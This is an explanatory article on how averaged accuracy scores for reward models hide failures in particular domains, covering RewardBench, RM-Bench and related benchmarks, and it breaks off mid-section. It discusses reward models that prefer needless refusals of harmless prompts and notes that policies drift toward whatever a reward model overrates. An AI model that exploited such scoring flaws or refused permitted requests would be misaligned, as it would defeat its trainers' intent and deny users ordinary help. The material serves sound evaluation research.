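# How overall accuracy scores for reward models hide failures in particular domains

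## What reward model accuracy measures and what an average can conceal

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score, meant to be higher for better answers. Developers of large language models use these scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model to write better ones. The language model whose answers are scored is called the policy. Developers use a reward model in place of human judges, who cannot read every answer that a training run produces.

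Researchers usually summarize a reward model's quality with one accuracy score, averaged over chat, mathematics, code, safety and other kinds of task. This average can be high even when the model fails almost completely at one kind of task. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how low the accuracy on one kind of task can be for a given average.

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of post-training, the training stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. When a program can check an answer, developers often train on the result of that check instead of a reward model's score. Reward models matter most for qualities a program can't check, such as tone or helpfulness, but their test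 sets also cover mathematics and code.

### Learning from preference pairs

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The labels come from people or, often, from another language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the classic method. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced between six pairs (from four answers) and 36 (from nine). The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model with six billion parameters.

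To build the reward model, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. What connects that number to the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. Raising $e$ to the power of each score gives that answer's strength, a positive number. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The right-hand form shows that only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of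 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability above. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. When the rejected answer scores higher, the loss keeps growing as the gap between the two scores widens.

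Some newer reward models, usually called generative reward models, are language models that write out an evaluation before they give a verdict. Researchers still test them in much the same way. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026), a paper on these models, reports the fraction of cases in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward for each part of one of its benchmarks.

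### Two uses for the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy itself does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query, often rely on related techniques.

The other use is training, and the best-known algorithm for it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Over many batches of prompts, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before training. Newer algorithms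 such as GRPO compute the update differently but can use a reward model in the same way.

In best-of-N sampling, a scoring error gives one user a worse answer than was available, while in PPO it can train the policy to write more such answers.

### Pairwise accuracy

To test a reward model, researchers take preference pairs that it did not train on and count how often it gets the order right. For N pairs,

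$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > r(x_i, y_i^{r}) \,\right]$$

where $r(x_i, y_i^{c})$ is the score of the chosen answer to prompt $x_i$, $r(x_i, y_i^{r})$ is the score of the rejected one, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, used this measure for RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, and it remains standard.

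Four invented pairs show how it works. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability for the chosen answer.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Scores (chosen, rejected) | Correct order? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a bakery | A fitting name | An off-topic reply | 2.1, 0.4 | Yes | 85% |
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 112 | 1.3, 1.2 | Yes | 52% |
| Write a function that sorts a list | Working code | Code with a bug | −0.5, −3.0 | Yes | 92% |
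| How do I get into my neighbour's flat unseen? | A refusal | Detailed instructions | 0.2, 3.9 | No | 2% |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the pairwise accuracy is 75%. The working code has a negative score, lower than the burglary instructions, but this does not affect the accuracy because only answers to the same prompt are compared.

Accuracy does not depend on the size of the difference between the two scores either. The multiplication pair is right by a tiny margin and the sorting pair by a wide one, and each adds one to the count. The burglary pair is wrong by 3.7 points, which lowers accuracy no more than a miss by 0.01 would. The training loss does depend on the size of the difference, and the burglary pair makes up about four fifths of the total loss over the four pairs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the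 general point that accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives that policy's likely answers nearly the same score. This is one reason why accuracy predicts the results of training imperfectly.

An accuracy figure should also be compared with chance. With two answers, random choice is right 50% of the time. Some tests use one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and count a success only when the chosen answer scores highest, which random choice achieves 25% of the time. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor on pairs but much better on sets of four. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with sets of four, reports both measures. If a reward model scores the chosen answer above only two of the three rejected answers, it gets two of three pairs right but fails the set.

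### How low one domain can be

Benchmarks divide their test pairs into domains, parts defined by the kind of task, and average the domain accuracies into a headline score. If $a_d$ is the accuracy in domain $d$ and $w_d$ the weight of that domain, with all the weights adding up to 1, the headline score is

$$A = \sum_d w_d \, a_d$$

Benchmarks differ in how they weight domains. A per-prompt average weights each domain by its share of the test prompts, while an equal-domain average gives every domain the same weight.

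Now suppose that a reader knows only the headline score A and wants to know how bad the accuracy $a$ could be in a single domain with weight $w$. The other domains together have weight $1 - w$. Call their average accuracy $b$. Then

$$A = w\,a + (1 - w)\,b$$

For a fixed A, the hidden domain is at its worst when everything else is at its best, and $b$ cannot exceed 1. Setting $b = 1$ and solving for $a$ gives the lower bound. Since no accuracy is below zero, the bound stops there:

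$$a_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{A - (1 - w)}{w}\right)$$

A headline accuracy of 90% means a headline error rate of 10%. In the worst case, all the errors fall in one domain, and the error rate there is the headline error rate divided by the domain's weight.

RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) weights six domains equally. A reward model with an overall score of 90% could therefore score as low as 40% in one domain, if it scored 100% in the other five. On a test with two answers per prompt, 40% would be worse than choosing at random. One of the six domains combines accuracy with a test of score margins, but the arithmetic holds for any score between 0 and 1.

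An overall score guarantees no minimum accuracy in a domain whose weight is no larger than the overall error rate. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, and 160 of them (8.6%) test precise instruction following, meaning whether an answer obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". If the benchmark counted every prompt equally, a model could score 90% overall with about 186 errors. Those errors could include all 160 of these prompts, leaving the model with 0% accuracy in that domain.

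| Headline score | Floor at weight 1/4 | Floor at weight 1/6 | Floor at weight 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 95% | 80% | 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

These floors are worst cases, and real reward models rarely come near them because they make mistakes in every domain. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top entry in Malik and colleagues' results, had a headline score of 84.1%. At that score, the floor for one of six equally weighted domains is about 5%, so a reader who knows only the headline score can rule out very little. The model's lowest domain score was in fact 66.3%, in precise instruction following.

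The gaps in published results are still large enough to matter. In the 2024 RewardBench results, a reward model built on the open language model Mistral 7B (reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct) had an overall score of 76.9%. It scored 97.8% on ordinary chat and 50.7%, about what random guessing would score, on Chat Hard, a domain of trick questions and of rejected answers that look good but miss the request. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with an overall accuracy of 90%. It was wrong 34.5% of the time on women with darker skin and 0.8% of the time on men with lighter skin.

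Not every average misleads this much. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how evenly each model performed across the parts of each benchmark. Evenness varied widely between benchmarks. Removing questions from over-represented parts barely changed overall accuracy on the even benchmarks but changed it significantly on the uneven ones. The study tested language models rather than reward models, but the averaging works the same way. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether a benchmark is even or uneven.

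### Three choices behind a headline score

For a given reward model, three choices by the maker of a test fix the headline score.

A reward model's accuracy depends partly on which pairs go into the test. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same face classifier would have scored far higher on a test made up of light-skinned faces. Accuracy also depends on who labeled the pairs. The InstructGPT researchers trained reward models on the preferences of some of their contractors. The models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' preferences with 69.6%.

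The lower bound also applies within a domain, so a high domain score can hide failure on a subset of the domain, such as a single source dataset. The safety domain of RewardBench has 740 pairs, 100 of which test whether the reward model scores a refusal above an offensive answer. At 90% accuracy on safety, the model makes 74 errors, and if all of them fell among those 100 pairs, its accuracy there would be 26%. Readers would see this failure only if the subset's accuracy were reported separately.

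The last choice is how to weight the tasks. Even a plain average assumes that every task is equally important. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language model tasks in which understanding sports counted for as much as causal reasoning. Different weights can change which model ranks higher. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which compares language models by their effects on people, weighting every component benchmark equally changed parts of the ranking, and leaving out a single component reversed the order of two closely matched models on the positive measures.

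## Choosing the response pairs in the test set

A reward model's accuracy in a single domain can range from about 30% to 90% depending on how the test's makers pair the answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on top of the open language model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on chat questions, each with one correct answer and one that contained an error. On the same questions, the model scored the correct answer higher 90.5% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, 73.2% when both answers had the same style, and 29.9% when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. A benchmark that mixed these three kinds of pair equally would report a chat accuracy of 64.5%, while one that used only the first kind would report 90.5%.

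### Where the rejected answer comes from

The easiest way to get a better and a worse answer is to take one from a strong language model and the other from a weak one. The alpacaeval-easy subset of the original RewardBench, for instance, pairs answers from a very good model with answers from a poor one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that such pairs don't test whether a reward model can detect small errors. The two models' answers also differ in vocabulary, layout and length, so a reward model can get the pair right by recognizing the strong model's style.

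The alternative is to make the two responses nearly identical, changing only the part that matters. RewardBench's code pairs come close to this, since each contains a correct program and a faulty version of it. In the C++ subset, the correct programs average 261 tokens (the word pieces that language models read) and the faulty ones 259, so length doesn't indicate which program is correct.

In mathematics, a reward model's score can depend heavily on the source of the answers. *AceMath* (2024) compares two tests built on the same collection of competition problems. In RewardBench, a human wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can tell the two apart without checking the mathematics, and accuracy has passed 95%. In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution and language models produced nine wrong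 ones. Most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, though some of that drop comes from the correct solution having to beat nine wrong ones instead of one.

### Clear and slight differences in quality

Pairs also differ in how much better the better answer is. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one answer, on a scale that ran from "significantly better" down through "slightly better". The reward models were most accurate on the "significantly better" pairs, and accuracy fell steadily as the answers became more alike. Annotators also agreed with each other less on the similar pairs.

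The overall score can therefore depend heavily on the mix of clear and close pairs. Suppose a reward model gets 95% of the clear pairs right and 55% of the close ones (invented figures). It scores 87% on a test with 80% clear pairs and 63% on a test with 20% clear pairs.

RewardBench assigns some response pairs to domains by the gap between their quality grades. Three of its subsets use answers that already had grades out of ten. It put pairs of a 10 and a 1, and pairs of a 9 and a grade from 2 to 5, in the Chat domain. Pairs of a 7 or 8 and a 5 or 6 went into Chat Hard. The two domains therefore differ partly in how difficult their pairs are, and only partly in the kind of task.

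The right mix of close and distinct pairs isn't obvious. The Llama 2 paper argues that accuracy on distinct answers mattered most for improving its chat model. That makes sense if the policy still writes some very bad answers. It is less convincing for best-of-N sampling from a strong policy, where the reward model has to separate candidates that are often close in quality. However, a low score on close pairs may come from disputed labels.

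### Length and formatting

Many reward models score longer answers higher regardless of content. This raises accuracy when the preferred response in a pair is longer and lowers it when that response is shorter. In RewardBench, which response tends to be longer varies by subset.

| RewardBench subset | Domain | Pairs | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpacaeval-easy | Chat | 100 | 591 | 167 |
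| alpacaeval-hard | Chat | 95 | 412 | 137 |
| alpacaeval-length | Chat | 95 | 511 | 597 |
| llmbar-adver-neighbor | Chat Hard | 134 | 70 | 173 |
| llmbar-adver-GPTInst | Chat Hard | 92 | 170 | 377 |
| refusals-dangerous | Safety | 100 | 131 | 459 |
| xstest-should-respond | Safety | 250 | 189 | 107 |

In the Chat domain, 195 of the 358 pairs belong to subsets where the chosen answer is on average more than twice as long as the rejected one. In Chat Hard, 309 of the 456 pairs belong to subsets where the rejected answer is longer on average. A reward model that favors longer answers therefore gains accuracy on Chat and loses it on Chat Hard. Length may partly explain why the Mistral-based reward model did so much better on Chat than on Chat Hard, although the Chat Hard pairs are also harder in other ways.

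Safety has the opposite length bias, because refusals are short. Of its 740 pairs, 490 come from subsets with longer rejected answers. The other 250 use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the chosen answer is a full reply and the rejected one is a brief refusal. A reward model that gave short answers higher scores would look safe on most of this domain but do badly on the 250 harmless prompts.

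One remedy is to match the lengths of the two answers, as the alpacaeval-length subset roughly does. But a matched test can't show what the reward model will do when the longer answer is worse. Testing that requires varying the style of each answer separately.

### RM-Bench: every style against every other

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 228 in code, 529 in mathematics and 441 in safety. For most prompts, the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both answers.

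For the chat pairs, GPT-4o first answered a factual question. The researchers then showed it 23 worked examples of how to insert an error into a passage and had it insert one into its own answer. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, checking the mathematics against known solutions and the code with automatic tests.

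In the safety domain, the same model did not always write both responses. For 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the dangerous answer. For the other 157 prompts, which only sound dangerous ("How to kill an enemy in Video Game?"), GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answer and, when told to be over-cautious, the refusal. The safety pairs are much less subtle than the rest, and reward models do far better on them.

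Every answer then appears in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o removed the formatting to get a detailed plain-text version, and summarized that to get a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Combining three chosen versions with three rejected versions gives nine comparisons for each prompt, which form a 3 by 3 matrix:

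| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells where the correct answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy is the average of the three where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The overall score is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard.

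An example from the paper shows the difference between Normal and Hard. The prompt asks about Schrödinger's cat, and the correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B narrowly passed, scoring the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so the reward model failed.

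A reward model could ignore content, always score the more elaborate answer higher and pick at random when the styles match. It would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an overall score of 50%. On a benchmark made up only of Easy pairs, it would get 100%.

Liu, Yao and their coauthors tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy. On the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks more elaborate than the right one, it got 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

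These results are now out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a new series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected with a mixture of human and automatic checks. An experimental version, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It reached 96.0% overall and 93.5% on Hard.

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
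|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 57.5% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 46.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.0% | 45.5% | 75.2% | 92.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

Other recent systems score in the same range. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a language model that judges answers against explicit criteria. The model scored 92.4% overall and 86.2% on Hard. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the general-purpose language model Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.8% as a judge, and 91.5% when it also used the paper's own evaluation method.

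On RM-Bench, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has a higher average than Nemotron-340B-Reward, 71.0% to 69.5%, but a lower score on Hard pairs, 45.5% to 56.1%. Its lead comes mostly from pairs in which the correct answer was also the more elaborate one. Hard pairs make up a third of the average. If they made up more than about 42%, with the rest split evenly between Easy and Normal, Nemotron would have the higher average.

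The overall score can also stay almost the same when the model changes a lot. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs to make the reward model depend less on length and formatting, then retrained it. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while the overall score went from 66.9% to 66.4%. The largest loss was on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Accuracy on the Easy pairs there, where a full answer competes with a shorter refusal, dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Reweighting had reduced the influence of those pairs, and restoring their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop.

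A preference for short, plain answers also raises the Hard score, so a high Hard score doesn't prove that a reward model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on Hard than on Easy in 2024, as a model with that preference would. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores, in either direction, is a better sign of style bias than the Hard score alone.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found this opposite bias in newer reward models. For each school mathematics question in a set, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score both correct versions above the wrong one equally often. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones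 preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is among the models that overcorrected in this way. Yet its RM-Bench results, 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard, suggest a mild bias towards elaborate answers. The results may differ because the longer answers in RM-Bench add information, while those in Fein and colleagues' test mostly add words. Whatever the reason, a reward model's measured length bias depends on the response pairs used to test it.

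RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. It reports that one reward model strongly favored bare code without explanation, a bias that its matrix doesn't measure. RM-Bench also compares benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained on four reward models. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but with so few reward models, neither was statistically significant.

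### Two answers or four

The number of answers per prompt changes the score even when nothing else does. According to the comparison in Malik and colleagues, RewardBench and RM-Bench use two answers, while RewardMATH, RewardBench 2 and some others use more. With one chosen and three rejected answers, the reward model has to win three comparisons to get the prompt right. If it wins each with probability $p$, and the comparisons are independent, then

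$$P(\text{chosen answer scores highest}) = p^3$$

A pairwise accuracy of 90% becomes $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or about 73%. With nine rejected answers, as in RewardMATH, the exponent is nine.

| Pairwise accuracy | One of four, if independent | One of ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 13% |

Cubing the pairwise accuracy gives only a rough lower estimate of how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above all three rejected ones, because it assumes the three comparisons are independent. All three involve the same chosen answer, so a high score for it helps in each of them. With random scores, the formula gives $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, but the true chance level with four answers is 25%. If the scores of chosen and rejected answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a pairwise accuracy of 90% would correspond to a four-answer accuracy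 of about 78%, compared with the formula's 73%.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 71.8% on RewardBench 2, a fall of about 21 points. Cubing 93.1% gives 81%, so the change from one rejected response per prompt to three could explain up to about 12 of those points. The rest would have to come from harder pairs and other differences between the benchmarks.

The same reasoning applies to the drop from above 95% to around 30% in mathematics. Format alone would lower 95% to about 63%, which leaves roughly half of the drop to the answers themselves. Changing the format back to pairs separates the two causes more cleanly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) made ordinary pairs from RewardMATH's 483 problems by picking one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each.

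### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Most pairs in a fixed test are little help in deciding which of two good reward models is better, because both models get them right. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and ask a judge about only those.

They took 1,000 prompts from a pool that combined six existing benchmarks, after a language model had rewritten the prompts to make them less familiar and more complex. For each prompt they collected five answers from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything. Since reward models use different scales, the researchers rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, let $m_A$ be the rescaled score that reward model A gives the first answer minus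 the one it gives the second, and let $m_B$ be the same difference for reward model B. The discrepancy is

$$D = |m_A - m_B|$$

If A scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.2 and B scores them 0.3 and 0.7, the differences are 0.7 and −0.4, so D is 1.1.

Ten reward models make 45 possible matches. For each match, the researchers kept the ten answer pairs with the largest D, 450 in all, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each pair. They then turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows eight of the ten models with the RewardBench 2 scores that Liu, Zeng and their coauthors reported.

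| Reward model | Rank in the competition | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 48.3% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7% |
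| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1% |

The model with the best RewardBench 2 score came last in Luo and colleagues' ranking, and they conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate its robustness. The ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and answers. Claude's choices matched the majority view of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, so quirks in Claude's judgments are unlikely to explain the result.

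There are still reasons for caution. The rescaling depends on each reward model's most extreme scores, so one outlier can shrink all of that model's other score differences and change which pairs enter the test. Preferences about length may also affect the results. In several of the published examples, the losing reward model favored the shorter answer and the judge favored the fuller one, which fits the finding that newer Skywork models penalize long answers. Finally, the DeBERTa model finished eighth, above two of the newer Skywork models, even though it did no better than chance on the unpadded mathematics questions of Fein and colleagues.

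The main drawback of selecting pairs this way is that the result no longer estimates accuracy in ordinary use. When two reward models rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them agrees with the judge. The average agreement across all the competitors must therefore be close to 50%, however good they are, and for these ten models it is 49.9%. An agreement of 24.9% means that the judge usually disagreed with a reward model on the pairs where it differed most sharply from the other nine, not that three quarters of the model's everyday judgments are wrong.

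If two reward models are each right on 95% of ordinary pairs, they can disagree on at most 10% of them, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. From the 10,000 pairs that the 1,000 prompts provide, the competition selects only ten per match, all from the extreme end of these disagreements. Reweighting the results can't recover ordinary accuracy, because most ordinary pairs had no chance of selection. Estimating ordinary accuracy requires a separate random sample of pairs from the prompts and answers that the reward model will score in use.

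## Dividing the test set into domains and subgroups

Domain scores reveal a reward model's weakness only if most of the affected pairs fall in the same domain. Suppose that every domain is 90% English and 10% Hebrew, and that in each one a reward model gets 90% of the English pairs right but only 50% of the Hebrew ones. It would score 86% in chat, mathematics, code and safety alike, so comparing domains would not reveal the problem with Hebrew, but scoring each language separately would.

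Most benchmarks divide their pairs by type of task. A benchmark can also divide them by direction of error, language or dialect, user group, or the quality that makes one answer better than another.

### Opposite errors in one safety score

The safety domain of RewardBench has 490 pairs in which the refusal should score higher and 250 in which the full reply to a harmless prompt should score higher. The 2024 results from Lambert and colleagues include two models with opposite failings: UltraRM-13b, a trained reward model, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model whose word probabilities can serve as a reward score.

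| Safety subset | Pairs | UltraRM-13b | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 100 | 18.0% | 93.0% |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 100 | 21.0% | 83.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Do Not Answer, should refuse | 136 | 37.5% | 90.4% |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | 94.8% | 41.6% |
| All should-refuse pairs | 490 | 39.2% | 86.3% |
| Whole domain, by number of pairs | 740 | 58.0% | 71.2% |

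The last two rows are calculated from the subset sizes. The paper reports safety scores of 54.3% and 76.3% for these models, which don't match the scores calculated from its own counts.

UltraRM-13b usually scores the harmful answer above the refusal, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat often scores a needless refusal above a helpful answer. The two need opposite corrections, since adding refusals to the training data might help UltraRM-13b but would probably make Qwen1.5-14B-Chat worse. The domain score shows only a 13-point difference between the models.

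A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%. That beats UltraRM-13b and comes within about five points of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat.

RM-Bench also pools harmless and harmful safety prompts. In the debiasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on the harmless prompts, averaged over all the style combinations, fell from 87.8% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the harmful prompts barely changed, from 98.2% to 97.3%. The pooled safety score works out at 94.5% before and 88.4% after, a drop of about six points that hides the drop of nearly 16 points on harmless prompts.

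Splitting by direction takes little work because the test's makers already know which answer is the refusal. The two kinds of error can also have different causes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammography models, found that one type of abnormality, architectural distortion, made missed findings more likely. Breast density had no significant effect on missed findings but did affect false alarms.

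### A domain average near chance

RewardBench's Chat Hard domain combines ordinary pairs of answers that are close in quality with adversarial pairs from a collection called LLMBar. In the Neighbor subset, for instance, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2% on the whole domain.

| Chat Hard subset | Pairs | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
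|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench Hard | 37 | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 91.0% | 71.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 31.3% | 83.6% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 39.1% | 62.0% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 47.8% | 71.7% |
| Whole domain | 456 | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Starling-RM-34B's average of 57.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it combines 91% accuracy on the 137 ordinary pairs with 43% on the 319 adversarial ones. Its 31.3% on the 134 Neighbor pairs is too far below 50% to be chance, so something about the rejected answers consistently raises their scores. Length is one possible cause, since the rejected answers in this subset tend to be much longer.

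Scores below chance are therefore worth looking for. A subset at 50% may be too hard for the reward model, but one at 31% suggests a misleading cue that a developer can try to identify. Averaging these scores with those from easier subsets hides the difference.

### Dividing by type of task

Test sets are usually divided by task type, because source datasets already come sorted that way and a developer who finds a weakness in code knows what kind of training data to collect. A model's scores can differ widely between tasks. In the 2024 results, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 90.4% on Reasoning and 53.6% on Chat. *Open Rubric System* reports that on RewardBench 2, many reward models that output a single number score above 90% on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, but below 50% on precise instruction following.

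A broad domain can cover very different tasks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) divided machine learning questions into areas and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but differed sharply on online and sequential learning. These scores are for language models, but a reward model judging answers to such questions could be just as uneven.

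Conclusions from one domain can also fail in others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares outcome reward models, which judge a whole solution, with process reward models, which judge each step. Each type has a version that outputs only a number and a version that writes out its checks first. In mathematics, number-only process models did better than number-only outcome models, and the models that wrote out their checks did better still. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, however, a benchmark of ten-choice questions that includes law and health, number-only process models had no advantage. Process models that wrote out their checks fell behind the other types, and outcome models that wrote out their checks did best overall. The study measured best-of-N results and how well the models classified solutions as right or wrong,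 not pairwise accuracy.

A developer who tested only on mathematics could easily choose the wrong type of reward model. But the two experiments differed in how the training data was labeled as well as in subject. People labeled the steps in the mathematics data, while a language model labeled them for the other subjects and made more mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by number of steps, and found that the process models did considerably worse than the outcome models as solutions got longer. A process model is more likely to misjudge at least one step in a long solution, and it tends to reject solutions that make a mistake and later correct it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of the cases in the mathematics test. Dividing the test set by length, or by whether a solution recovers from an error, matches the causes of the failure more closely than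 dividing it by subject.

### What a domain name covers

Two benchmarks can use the same domain name for different tests. *RMGAP* divides its 1,097 cases into Chat, Writing, Reasoning and Safety domains. RewardBench uses three of the same names, but all four *RMGAP* domains test whether a reward model can match an answer's style to the user's request.

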